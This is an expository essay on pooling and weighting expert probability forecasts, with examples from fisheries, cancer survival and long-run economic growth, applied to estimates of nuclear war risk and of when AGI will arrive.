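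The linear pool suits experts with rival theories, only one of which can be true. The logarithmic pool is easier to defend when the experts hold similar views and differ mostly in how they judge the same evidence.

### Pushing the pooled forecast outwards

In the coin example, each expert said 2/3, so both pools give 2/3, but the two flips together justify 3/4. Forecasters sometimes correct for this by extremising, which means moving the pooled probability further towards 0 or 1. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that log odds measure the strength of evidence, so averaging them gives the opinion of someone whose evidence is only as strong as the average expert's. If every expert knows something the others don't, the analyst should add up their evidence instead.

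*Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) contrasts external Bayesianity, which concerns news that reaches every expert, with a rival requirement from Franz Dietrich and Christian List, which concerns news that reaches only one. Under their requirement, the analyst should get the same result whether that expert updates on the news before the analyst pools the opinions or the analyst applies the news to the pooled opinion. This leads to multiplying the experts' opinions together, so that private evidence accumulates.

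Kahn's model covers the cases in between. It measures how far the experts have moved in log odds from a shared prior, averages those movements, and multiplies the result by n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), the effective number of experts. Suppose two well-calibrated experts both started at 50% and now say 70% and 80%. Their combined forecast is 76% if ρ is 0.95, and 90% if they are independent. (Kahn's own example has slightly overconfident experts, which lowers the second figure to 88%.)

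According to *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), extremising has generally improved averaged forecasts, but the average of a team of superforecasters often needs very little or none. Their forecasts already agree closely and are probably near the best that the available information allows. Forecasts from people who rated their own expertise higher also seemed to need less extremising.

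The best multiplier for the log odds of a pooled forecast is hard to estimate without many similar questions whose answers are known. *aggregating forecasts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a study that put it between 1.161 and 3.921. A pooled forecast of 30% becomes 27% with the lowest multiplier in that range and 3.5% with the highest.

For nuclear war, even the direction of the adjustment is uncertain. Multiplying the log odds pushes every forecast away from 50%, so it lowers a forecast of 30%. But if the experts all started at 10% and their evidence brought them up to 30%, combining that evidence should raise the forecast further. With ten experts and ρ = 0.5, the multiplier is about 1.8, which changes the 30% forecast to 18% if the experts started at 50%, and to 56% if they started at 10%.

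No one knows what probabilities experts on nuclear war started from, or whether they all started from the same one. They also rely on many of the same public histories, and after a Delphi round or a SHELF meeting they have heard one another's reasons, so each has little evidence that the others lack. An analyst therefore does better to use the average of their probabilities without adjusting it.

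### Panels split by orders of magnitude

When experts disagree widely, the choice of pool can affect the combined forecast more than any one expert's answer. In the London example from March 2022, the highest forecast was four million times the lowest. If one expert says 10% and another says a four-millionth of that, the linear pool gives 5% and the logarithmic pool about 0.005%. The lower answer could be a thousand times higher and the linear pool would still give about 5%. In the logarithmic pool, however, one very low answer can pull the result down almost without limit, and an answer of zero makes it zero.

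Averages of quantities have a similar weakness. Cooke cites 49 panels in which the average of the experts' medians had a mean error of 1,472 times the true value. Averaging the experts' whole distributions and taking the median of the result reduced the mean error to 3.8 times the true value.

An average can also hide how a forecast should respond to new evidence. Suppose everyone on one panel says 30%, while half of another panel says 1% and half says 59%, so both average 30%. The analyst treats each camp as a single expert with α = 1, thinks one of the divided panel's two camps is right, and initially considers them equally likely to be. After 50 quiet years, the united panel's forecast for the following century falls to 26%, but the divided panel's falls to 17%, because those years count heavily against the 59% camp.

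A forecaster who fitted one gamma prior with α = 1 to the average would get 26% for both panels. To avoid that, the forecaster can keep a separate prior for each camp and update both the priors and their weights.

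## Entering a forecast as evidence with error

An analyst who uses virtual counts adopts the expert's opinion as his own prior. He can instead keep a vague prior and treat her forecast as a measurement that may be inaccurate. *Integrating Expert Knowledge and Recursive Bayesian Inference* (Figueira, Conesa and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two approaches. In the first, experts help to set the prior for a model's parameters. In the second, which statisticians call supra-Bayesian, experts estimate something observable, and an extra part of the model describes how their estimates relate to the truth. The output of a computer simulation can be treated in the same way as these expert estimates.

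### A forecast as a noisy reading

Take the expert who gives nuclear war a 30% chance in the next 100 years. The model has an unknown yearly rate λ, and each value of λ implies a chance of war within the century:

P = 1 − e^(−100λ)

The analyst treats the expert's 30% as an estimate, with some error, of P, the probability implied by the true annual rate. It is convenient to model her answer as a draw from a beta distribution with parameters c × P and c × (1 − P). Her answer is then right on average, with a standard deviation of √(P(1 − P)/(c + 1)), so a high c describes an accurate expert. Updating favours the rates that make an answer of 30% likely. At 2% a year, for example, P is 86%, and only a very inaccurate forecaster would say 30%.

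He still needs a prior for λ. Suppose that before hearing from her he considers every value of P equally likely. This sounds like knowing nothing, but it equals a gamma prior of 1 virtual event in 100 virtual years, and it gives war a 50% chance. Her answer pulls the forecast down from there, by an amount that depends on c:

| Typical error when the true chance is 30% | c | Forecast after she says 30% | Forecast after 50 more quiet years | Equivalent virtual events (α) |
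|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 4 | 39% | 36% | 2.5 |
| 10 points | 20 | 32% | 31% | 7 |
| 5 points | 83 | 30% | 30% | 26 |

The last column gives the α of a gamma prior that produces the same initial forecast and the same fall after the 50 years. Halving the typical error from 10 points to 5 nearly quadruples α. The noise parameter c therefore determines how far the forecast falls, as α did before, and the right row can't be inferred from the expert's 30%.

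The analyst now has to judge how accurate the expert is, instead of finding out how firmly she holds her view. Choosing c is no easier than finding the earlier number, but the change is an improvement if he has reason to distrust a confident expert, because he can set c low however certain she says she is.

The form of the error matters too, especially for small probabilities. With c = 20, an expert forecasting an event whose true chance is 1% would typically be wrong by 2.2 percentage points, more than twice the chance itself. An analyst who expects her to be wrong by some factor, whatever the size of the risk, can put the error on the logarithm of the rate instead. If the error there has standard deviation s, and his prior is flat on the same scale, her answer is worth

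α = 1 / (e^(s²) − 1)

virtual events, in the sense that a gamma prior with this α has the same ratio of standard deviation to mean. A typical error of a factor of three makes her forecast worth 0.4 virtual events, a factor of two makes it worth 1.6, and an error of 10% makes it worth about 110.

### Loss-adjusted posteriors

Cooney and White let the expert supply the noise herself. She gives a whole distribution for some observable quantity, such as the median lifetime of a machine, and the analyst penalises parameter values to the extent that they imply something she finds unlikely:

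posterior(θ) ∝ exp(−loss(g(θ), φ)) × prior(θ)

Here θ is the model's parameter, g(θ) is the observable quantity it implies, and φ describes the expert's distribution for that quantity. If there are data, the analyst multiplies the right-hand side by their likelihood. The rule comes from Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, who showed in 2016 that a loss function can update beliefs coherently. Ordinary Bayesian updating is the special case in which the loss is minus the log-likelihood. Cooney and White generally use minus the log of the expert's density as the loss, so the exponential equals that density.

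In their first example, lifetimes have a constant hazard λ, so the median lifetime is ln 2/λ. The expert's belief about the median is log-normal, centred on 0.73 time units, with a standard deviation of 0.34 on the log scale. They chose these values to match the mean and variance of an opinion worth ten virtual observations. The resulting distribution for the median is exactly the expert's if the analyst starts with a uniform prior on the mean lifetime, but not if he starts with a uniform prior on λ.

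This happens because equal steps in the rate λ do not correspond to equal steps in the lifetime. A uniform prior on λ implies a density for the median proportional to 1/median², which favours short lifetimes. Multiplying the expert's log-normal by this density lowers its centre by a factor of e^(2 × 0.34²), from 0.73 to 0.58. The analyst has therefore shortened the expected lifetime by a fifth with a prior that was meant to add no information.

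The distortion grows quickly with the expert's uncertainty, so it is much worse for rare events. Suppose she puts the median wait for a nuclear war at 200 years, with a 95% range from 28 to 1,420, which is a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale. A uniform prior on the yearly rate would move the centre of her distribution to 27 years, below the bottom of her range.

Cooney and White offer two remedies. If the analyst can calculate what his prior implies for the observable quantity, he can cancel that implication by adding a term to the loss. This is seldom possible in models with several parameters, where he can instead make the observable quantity a parameter, give it the uniform prior, and calculate λ from it. They also recommend running the model with the expert's opinion and no data, to check whether it reproduces her distribution.

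The method handles opinions that a conjugate prior can't represent, such as a histogram or a heavy-tailed distribution that loses influence more easily when data contradict it. The opinion's weight can then no longer be read from the formula, so the analyst has to estimate it. In one example, 13 people followed a strength-training programme, and the data alone gave an estimate of their average improvement with a standard deviation of 0.67. An expert's estimate had a standard deviation of 1.5, which makes her opinion worth 13 × (0.67/1.5)², or about 2.6 participants. This figure doesn't depend on how far her estimate is from the data.

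An expert's 30% probability of nuclear war doesn't fit this framework directly. Cooney and White require a quantity that the parameters determine completely, as λ determines P. If she is unsure of the rate, her 30% is an average over many values of P. The noisy-reading model doesn't represent this difference, so c has to account for it. To use a loss function, the analyst would have to ask how she spreads her belief over P, which again raises the awkward question of what proportion of worlds like ours would escape a war. Because she sets the width of that distribution, any overconfidence passes directly into the result.

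### Learning an expert's bias from known answers

The supra-Bayesian approach began as a way for analysts to judge an expert's errors for themselves. Morris proposed in 1974 that a decision maker should treat an expert's statement as data, with a likelihood describing how probable that statement would be under each possible truth. Robert Winkler's 1981 version allowed experts' errors to be correlated. Dennis Lindley showed in 1982 how to estimate an expert's calibration from events with known outcomes, as with weather forecasts, and then extended the idea to continuous quantities.

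Perälä, Vanhatalo and Chrysafi (2020) built a modern version for fisheries in *Calibrating Expert Assessments Using Hierarchical Gaussian Process Models*. Managers want to know a stock's current biomass as a fraction of its biomass before fishing began, but about 80% of the world's exploited stocks have no formal assessment. In an earlier experiment, six fisheries experts, two of them experienced, estimated this fraction for 18 fully assessed stocks and two simulated ones. The experts saw only the sort of data available for a poorly studied stock, such as catch history and a few length measurements. They tended to overestimate low fractions and underestimate high ones.

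In the model, when the true fraction is x, an expert's best estimate falls around some value μ(x), so her bias is μ(x) − x. The only advance assumption about the shape of μ is that it changes smoothly, and the model estimates the shape from stocks with known answers. One version also estimates a reliability factor for each expert's stated certainty. An expert who claims the precision of 40 observations, but whose errors are as large as those expected from ten, would get a factor of about a quarter. Another version lets experts with similar experience share part of their bias.

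To test the model, Perälä and colleagues hid one stock's answer at a time, estimated the biases from the other 19, and corrected the six estimates for the hidden stock. The score below is the geometric average, over the 20 stocks, of the probability density that each method gave to the true fraction. A uniform guess, which uses no expert, scores 1.

| Method | Average density at the true value |
|---|---|
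| Best bias model | 1.18 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 1.04 |
| Uniform guess | 1.00 |
| Best single expert | 0.99 |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 0.27 |
| Worst single expert | 0.001 |

No expert alone did better than a uniform guess, mainly because this score penalizes confident errors heavily. Correcting for bias helped, but the gain was small for 19 known answers. Perälä and colleagues attribute the small gain to one or two stocks where the correction failed completely, and say that the experts were informative about most of the others. The best version of the model ignored how certain the experts said they were. Another version scored only 0.26, mostly because of a very bad estimate of one stock, so an elaborate correction can also do harm.

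All of this requires similar cases with known answers. Perälä and colleagues assume that the stocks, and the experts' knowledge of them, are similar enough for an expert's bias about one stock to reappear with another. They note that nothing carries over between cases that are too different. Even suitable cases can mislead if an expert already knows some of the answers, or changes her estimates because she expects the analyst to correct them.

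Nuclear war has no such set of cases, and the nearest substitutes point to different corrections. Over 25 years, the forecasters in Tetlock's long-range study overestimated proliferation by half and slightly underestimated border changes. An analyst could argue for leaving the proliferation specialists' estimate of an 11% chance of nuclear use unchanged, lowering it to 7% to correct for the first error, or raising it to 13% to correct for the second.

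Without known answers, the analyst can include an unknown bias but can't learn anything about it. A single forecast depends on the truth and the bias together, so uncertainty about the bias adds to the noise. Adding experts doesn't reduce a bias they all share. Suppose each expert's rate is typically wrong by an independent factor of two. By the formula for errors on the log scale, ten such experts count as about 20 virtual events. If they also share a bias that is typically a factor of two, they count as 1.4, slightly less than a single unbiased expert.

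Perälä and colleagues also require the expert to have background information that the analyst lacks, because otherwise her estimate would tell him nothing more. Fisheries experts meet this condition because they know things that are hard to write down, such as how fishermen report their catches. An expert on nuclear war may also know things the analyst doesn't, but her forecast partly reflects the 77-year record, so he can count that record twice, as he can with virtual data.

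### Survival beyond the end of a trial

Health economists regularly combine expert opinion with data that stop too early to show long-term survival. Agencies deciding whether to pay for a new treatment need to know how long patients will live, but a trial may have followed them for only a year or two. Several survival curves can fit the early deaths equally well and then diverge. *Structured expert elicitation to inform long-term survival extrapolations using alternative parametric distributions* cites a trial for which estimated average survival ranged from 1.19 years under one model to 11.22 under another.

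*Integrating expert opinion with clinical trial data to extrapolate long-term survival* (Cope, Ayers and colleagues, 2019) concerns tisagenlecleucel, a treatment that reprogrammes a patient's own immune cells to attack leukaemia. The ELIANA trial had tested it on children and young adults whose disease had returned or resisted other treatment, and had produced 1.5 years of survival data. In May 2017, seven specialists separately estimated the percentage of patients who would be alive after 2, 3, 4 and 5 years. For each time point they gave the highest plausible value, then the lowest, then the most likely. An online tool adapted from SHELF showed them the trial's survival curve and their own answers, and blocked survival rates that rose over time.

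Cope and colleagues converted each specialist's percentages into a chance of dying in each interval and added these to the trial data as artificial data. They fitted a separate curve for each specialist and then combined the seven results, so that recruiting more specialists would not by itself narrow the range. The specialists then met in an anonymous online chat and agreed on the Gompertz curve, which allows the hazard to fall steadily over time.

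The first two estimates can be checked against later follow-up. Cope and colleagues compared the two-year figure with longer-term results from the trial, and *CAR-T Cell Therapies in B-Cell Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia* reports survival at three years.

| Years after treatment | Estimated survival (95% interval) | Observed survival (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67.5% (49.5–83.1) | 66% (54–76) |
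| 3 | 61.1% (39.5–81.3) | 62.8% (50.7–72.7) |
| 4 | 57.2% (31.5–80.7) | |
| 5 | 54.9% (24.5–80.5) | |

The estimates were very close, but only partly because of the specialists. The Gompertz curve gave similar central estimates without them, and six of the seven specialists had been too pessimistic about the second year. They mainly narrowed the range. They also helped to choose the curve, which matters a great deal when the alternative curves diverge.

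Cooney and White (2023), in *Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models*, reanalysed the trial with the longer follow-up and a loss function. Before using the specialists' opinions about years 4 and 5, they compared the opinions about years 2 and 3 with what had since happened. The pooled opinions overlapped well with the data, and did so better than most individual opinions. For years 4 and 5, the linear pool had three peaks because the specialists' opinions fell into separate groups. Its 95% interval for year 4 ran from 28% to 70%.

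Even such a vague opinion affected the choice of model. A constant hazard fitted best on the data alone. Once the specialists' views were included, the three best models all allowed the hazard to fall in later years, although the differences in fit were small. The specialists judged that patients who survive the first years may well be cured, which the early deaths couldn't establish.

Cooney and White also simulated trials to see how wrong an expert can be and still improve the estimate. When the analyst used the right type of curve, including the expert's opinion generally helped as long as her survival estimate was within 25% of the truth. When the analyst used the wrong type, it helped even if she underestimated survival by 40%. Forecasts of nuclear war would rarely meet either standard. If one expert says 1% and another says 10%, at least one of them is wrong by a factor of three or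 more.

### Economic growth to 2300

The second precedent has a much longer horizon. The social cost of carbon is the damage done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide, and American regulators use it to judge climate rules. Because the gas stays in the atmosphere for so long, the calculation needs projections of income and population two or three centuries ahead, but most stop at 2100. *The Social Cost of Carbon* (Rennert, Prest and colleagues, 2021) describes how Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, extended them to 2300.

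For economic growth, the team began with a Bayesian model by Müller, Stock and Watson, which extrapolates the slow movements in each country's past income per person. The institute also surveyed ten economists, including Daron Acemoglu and Robert Gordon, in 2019 and 2020. Nine of them answered 11 test questions for Cooke's classical model. Their calibration scores ranged from 0.0003 to 0.71, and six passed the usual threshold of 0.05. Choosing weights to give the best score would have given one economist all the weight. Rennert and colleagues instead used all six who passed, with weights from 3% to 30%, because removing any one of them then changed the result little.

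The survey's effect on the statistical model is clearest at the extremes. In a few of the model's simulated futures, growth averaged below −1% or above 5% a year until 2300. At 5%, income per person would rise more than 800,000-fold, to over $10 billion. No country has grown that fast for even a century. Rennert and colleagues attribute these results to the model's assumptions about the shape of its distributions, which the historical data barely constrain at such extremes.

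They therefore set limits on growth for each horizon. For periods up to 150 years, they looked up the fastest and slowest growth that any country had sustained. Over 50 years, these were 7.0% a year in Equatorial Guinea and −2.4% in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They took a second pair of limits from the weighted economists, who gave growth a 0.5% chance of falling below −0.88% a year and a 0.5% chance of exceeding 5.1%. At each horizon they used whichever limit was looser and moved any projection outside it to that limit. This changed less than 1% of the projections in each tail.

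In this step, the experts override the model only where it extrapolates far beyond its data. The correction is mild, since growth at the upper limit of 5.1% would still multiply incomes about a million times by 2300. Nobody alive today will be able to check the economists' forecasts for that year.

Rennert and colleagues are less willing to extrapolate emissions. They consider history a reasonable guide to population and economic activity, but future emissions depend on technologies and policies that have no precedent in the record. The institute ran a separate survey of ten emissions experts in 2021.

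### What AGI forecasts lack

AGI resembles the emissions problem more than the growth problem, and it lacks the kind of data and the accepted measures that made both precedents work. The leukaemia specialists were forecasting outcomes for a group of patients whom doctors were already following, and the economists had long income records from many countries. AI research has only one history, and AGI has not yet arrived. Death and income per person also have accepted measures, whereas experts who agree about a machine's abilities may still disagree about whether it counts as AGI.

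The trial had partial data on the process the specialists were forecasting, since some patients had died and others had survived. An analyst could therefore use the early part of a forecast to judge the rest. A specialist who had predicted 80% survival at two years, or 50%, would have fallen outside the range the trial later reported, and the analyst could have discounted her forecast for year five. Two years without AGI, however, would barely distinguish an expert who gives it a 50% chance within 20 years from one who gives it 50% within 40. If each assumes a constant hazard, the first would have put the chance of no AGI in those two years at 93% and the second at 97%. Benchmark scores arrive much faster, but they measure something else, so an analyst who uses them must also assume how they relate to AGI.

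## Applying the method to the arrival of AGI

A forecaster who doesn't want to guess how benchmark scores relate to AGI can still count the years in which nobody has built it. The most developed attempt at this is Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Davidson defines AGI as one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost.

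Davidson imagines someone who has lived in isolation since 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched the field of AI. Each year this person receives one letter, with figures on AI researchers and computing power and the news that AGI does not exist. Davidson asks what chance this person should give AGI of arriving by the end of 2036. He chose that year so that readers could compare his answer with a 2016 forecast by Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, who had put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years above 10%.

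### Four inputs

Laplace's rule is the obvious starting point. AGI did not arrive in any of the 64 years from 1957 to 2020, so the rule gives a 65/81 chance that it will not arrive in the next 16 either, which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson thinks this is much too high, because the same rule would have given the people at Dartmouth a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% in their first ten. His shorter companion piece, *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, compares the rule to guessing that a building finished a month ago will stand for about another month. General knowledge about buildings is a better basis for an estimate than this one's age.

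His alternative keeps the beta prior but lets the forecaster choose four inputs, which Laplace's rule fixes in advance:

| Input | In Laplace's rule | His preferred value |
|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability, the chance that the first trial produces AGI | 1/2 | 1/300, within a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 |
| Number of virtual successes | 1 | 1, or possibly 0.5 |
| Start date | 1956, when applied to AGI | Mostly 1956, with some weight on 2000 |
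| Trial | One calendar year | A year, a 1% increase in total research effort, or a 1% increase in computing power |

If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is

1 / (N + n/v)

A virtual success is the same as a virtual event. With v = 1, a first-trial probability of 1/300 is equivalent to one virtual event in 299 virtual years before the record begins, plus one virtual trial for the event itself. The probability of no AGI in the next m years is (299 + n)/(299 + n + m). For the 16 years after 2020, this is 363/379, so the probability of AGI by 2036 is 4.2%.

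The first-trial probability affects the forecast more than any other input:

| First-trial probability | Chance in the first 16 years (1957–1972), before any failures | Chance in 2021–2036, after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 94% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 25% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 1/3000 | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Sixty-four failures should greatly lower the forecast of someone who expected success at once, but they should barely change the forecast of someone who expected to wait a thousand years. A forecaster who gives AGI a 1% chance by 2036 can't justify that estimate by pointing to decades of failure, because nearly all of the pessimism comes from the prior.

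Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a visual guide to the report, mistakenly gives 4% as the best guess for the first-trial probability. The report's figure is 1/300, or 0.33%, and 4% is the resulting chance of AGI by 2036. A first-trial probability of 4% would have meant a 50% chance of AGI by 1980 and, given that AGI had not arrived by 2020, a 15% chance by 2036.

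### Where 1/300 comes from

No one can observe how often first years of AI research succeed, since there has been only one. Davidson instead asks how long comparable achievements have taken. With one virtual success, a chance x of success within y years corresponds to

N − 1 = y × (1 − x) / x

A 25% chance within 100 years, for example, gives N − 1 = 300, or a first-trial probability of about 1/300. He applies this kind of reasoning to four reference classes:

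| Reference class | Evidence | Implied first-trial probability | Influence on his estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 11 successes, with a median time of 75 years | Above 1/3000; 1/300 on a conservative view and 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Two cases, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions | Below 1/130 | Some |
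| Transformative technologies that scientists were pursuing in 2020 | About ten projects, of which he expects fewer than 0.5 to succeed in a decade | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter assumption | Little |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Mathematicians resolve about 1 in 170 open conjectures a year | About 1/170 | Least |

The 11 examples in the most influential class are all successes, which is an obvious weakness. He allows for this in the conservative estimate, but he has no count of the fields that tried and failed. The mathematical conjectures have the best data, collected by AI Impacts, but he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

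The limit of 1/130 depends on the assumption that a transformation is more likely in a year with more technological progress, which concentrates most of the chance in recent times. Without that assumption, two transformations in some 10,000 years would suggest a very small yearly chance. The class of current projects is a check on consistency. If AGI gets a high probability because a scientific field is working on it, the other ambitious projects should too, and a forecaster would then predict far more breakthroughs per decade than have ever occurred.

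Davidson weighs the four classes by judgement rather than with a formula. He calls all the arguments fairly weak and accepts that others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more in either direction. A factor of three each way gives a range of 1.6% to 8.9% for the chance of AGI by 2036. Reviewers proposed other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold, which would give a much lower figure.

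### Virtual successes and the start date

Davidson chooses the number of virtual successes by the method of hypothetical future samples, acting as his own expert. He imagines a forecaster who starts with a probability of 1/100 a year and then sees 50 years of failure. With a tenth of a virtual success, her estimate would fall to 1/600, which he considers far too large a drop because 50 failures are not very surprising at 1/100. With ten virtual successes, her estimate would still be 1/110 after a century of failure, even though she would have given such a century only about a 37% chance. With one virtual success, it would fall to 1/150 after 50 years and 1/200 after 100, which he finds most reasonable.

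He also has a practical reason for using one virtual success. If the first-trial probability is 1/N, success then has a 50% chance of coming within N − 1 trials, so a forecaster can easily convert one to the other. Halving the virtual successes lowers the 2036 forecast only slightly, from 4.2% to 3.6%, when the first-trial probability is 1/300, but from 8.9% to 6.4% when it is 1/100. Even this larger drop would shrink if the forecaster held her chance of success within the first century fixed, because she would then have to raise the first-trial probability.

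The start date should be the point before which failure is almost no evidence about later chances. Besides 1956, he considers 1945, when the first digital computer appeared, and 2000, when a billion dollars could first buy roughly as much computing power as a human brain might need. At 1/300, starting in 1945, 1956 or 2000 gives 4.1%, 4.2% or 4.8%, respectively.

Someone could also argue that people have wanted to automate their work since about 5000 BC. Counting every year since then as a full trial lowers the forecast to 0.22%, but it gives a year in the Bronze Age as much weight as 2019. When Davidson weights each year by its technological progress, using French income per person as a guide, the nearly 7,000 years before 1956 count as only 139 trials and the forecast rises to 3.1%. Weighting by world population gives 168 trials and a forecast of 2.9%.

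### Counting research and computing power

AI research has grown faster than most fields, so a calendar year may contain more than an ordinary year's worth of progress. In another version, a trial is a 1% increase in all the researcher-years spent on AI so far. The justification comes from a model of technological progress by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects present productivity, and Jones argues that it is below 1. Solving the equation gives A roughly proportional to R^(1/(1−φ)), where R is the total number of researcher-years so far. Each 1% increase in R therefore raises A by a roughly constant percentage. Davidson also assumes that every 1% increase in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

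Research fields typically grow by about 4.3% a year, while AI research grows by 11% according to his preferred source. At 11%, a year contains about 2.5 times as many 1% steps as a year in a typical field. If AI research had grown at that rate throughout, the 64 years to 2020 would count as about 159 typical years and the next 16 as about 40. The formula then gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, which matches his central estimate for this version. Faster growth adds both past failures and future chances, but the future chances matter more when the first-trial probability is low.

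Another version treats each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system as a trial. Falling prices and a surge in spending had made that computing power grow especially fast, so he expected many more trials before 2036. This version also gives half its weight to starting the count when computing on the scale of a human brain first became affordable, which removes many of the early failures.

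| Definition of a trial | Low estimate for 2036 | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| All versions combined | 1% | 8% | 18% |

For the central estimate, he initially gives each of the three definitions a weight of 30% and the possibility that AGI is impossible a weight of 10%. The weighted average is 8.1%. His full calculation also gives a 15% weight to a start date of 2000 and adjusts the weights by Bayes' rule, which reduces the weight of any version that made AGI before 2021 likely. For 2100, the combined figures are 5%, 20% and 35%.

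The adjustment gives a further reason to avoid a high first-trial probability, which would make a run of failures strong evidence that AGI is impossible. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to "impossible" and the rest to a single version with yearly trials. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of 64 failures in a row was 82%, so the probability of "impossible" rises only to 12%. Under Laplace's rule, which sets the first-trial probability at 1/2, the chance of those failures was 1 in 65, and the probability of "impossible" would rise to 88%.

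### What the reviewers objected to

Open Philanthropy commissioned three academic reviews of a draft, which had a central estimate of about 7% and a range of 1% to 17%. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser criticised one figure, 7.3%, as too precise given how vague the question was and how many inputs rested on personal judgement, and they wanted a wider range. They also raised the possibility that evidence of this kind doesn't justify any exact probability, which would be a problem for any single number, even one with a wide range around it.

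In his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), the economist Robin Hanson objects mainly to the shape of the report's forecast. The report's model makes AGI most likely in the first year and a little less likely in each later one. If the true distribution is concentrated around some later date, the model's forecast will differ from it most in the early years. Hanson would trust such a model more for a median date than for the chance of an early arrival, but the report's main results are all chances of early arrival. Even by 2100, its central estimate of the chance that AGI has arrived is only 20%.

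Davidson had tested something close to this, using models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. In these models, the yearly chance of AGI starts near zero, climbs to a peak and then declines slowly. After about 50 years, it was within a factor of two of the yearly chance in his simpler model. This answers Hanson only for a forecaster who has no idea how many steps remain, because the agreement comes from averaging over every possible number of remaining steps, including one.

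Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, thought 7% was probably as reasonable as any other single estimate, but he objected to making one because a single probability doesn't show how firmly the forecaster holds it. He also doubted that fixed inputs could account for events such as a government hostile to AI, or a country attacking a rival to stop it from getting AGI first. He pointed out that if AGI needed three breakthroughs, a forecaster would have to recalculate the inputs after each one. He preferred to keep a set of weighted probability distributions and to choose actions that limit regret.

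In his reply, Davidson worked through an example. Preparing for AGI is worth 3 if it is near and 0 if it is far away, while not preparing is worth 1 either way. Of five equally weighted forecasts, four say that AGI is far away and one says it is near. The average value of preparing is 0.6, which is less than 1, so someone who maximises expected value won't prepare. But the largest possible regret is 1 from preparing and 2 from not preparing, so someone who wants to limit their worst regret will prepare. The average of the five forecasts, a 20% chance that AGI is near, would be enough to make the first decision but not the second. Davidson accepted the point and left other decision rules to later work.

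### Six more years without AGI

If 2026 ends without AGI, the record will contain 70 failures instead of 64. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of no AGI in the ten years to 2036 is 369/379, so the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 4.2% to 2.6%.

Almost all of this fall comes from having 10 years left instead of 16. The estimated chance for the next year moves only from 1/364 to 1/370, and the chance over the next 16 years is still 4.2%, so six years without AGI barely change the estimate of how hard it is to achieve. In 2025, AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had thought very unlikely, but under yearly counting 2025 counts only as one more failure.

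In 2021 Davidson thought that leaving out partial progress made his near-term forecasts too high, because the best systems were far from AGI. By 2026 many forecasters would expect the same omission to make his forecasts too low. Davidson always intended the result as a starting point for readers to adjust based on what they know about current systems, but the counting formula contains no rule for making that adjustment.

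Halpern's three breakthroughs show how much such knowledge can matter. Suppose they must happen in order, and the next one always has a constant hazard of 5% a year. The chance of AGI within ten years is then 1.4% if none has happened yet, 9% if one has, and 39% if two have. A forecaster who counted only the years without AGI would give the same answer in all three cases, because that record is the same in each.

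### What the LEAP panel expects

Experts can take partial progress into account, at least informally. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, does better than a 90th-percentile professional did in 2025 on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

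The median expert gave this an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The definition allows a higher cost than Davidson's and compares machines with a good professional instead of any human, but it adds requirements for a product on sale and a vote by the panel. The wording of such questions can shift answers by decades, but definitions alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large. The 1/300 version, updated to the end of 2026, gives AGI a 17% chance by 2100.

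Because the dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, the analyst has to multiply their probabilities by 80% before calculating hazards. Otherwise the hazard would have to climb steeply towards 2100, simply because AGI would be certain by then. Treating the median answers as one curve that starts in 2026 gives:

| Period | Chance of AGI by the end of it | Chance during it, if AGI has not arrived before | Average hazard per year |
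|---|---|---|---|
| 2026–2039 | 20% | 20% | 1.7% |
| 2039–2050 | 40% | 25% | 2.6% |
| 2050–2065 | 60% | 33% | 2.7% |
| 2065–2100 | 80% | 50% | 2.0% |

This curve is an approximation, because each median may come from a different expert and perhaps no one on the panel holds this exact combination of views. The results are also sensitive to small changes. If the median expert had reached 25% in 2036 instead of 2039, the average hazard would have been 2.2% until 2036 and 2.1% from 2036 to 2050, though it would still have risen after 2050.

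### Why a constant unknown rate can't fit

A rising hazard is a problem for virtual counts, because the gamma model's estimate can only fall as years pass without the event. The same is true of any other prior over a constant rate, unless the forecaster knows the rate exactly, in which case the estimate stays flat. At any time, the estimate is the average rate across the possible worlds where the event has not yet happened, and worlds with high rates tend to drop out first. Its slope equals minus the variance of the rate among the remaining worlds.

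If the panel's average curve has a rising hazard, at least some of its members must expect one. Averaging the probabilities of experts who each expect a constant hazard can't produce a rising one. Reserving some probability for "never" can't either, because a world where AGI is impossible has a constant hazard of zero.

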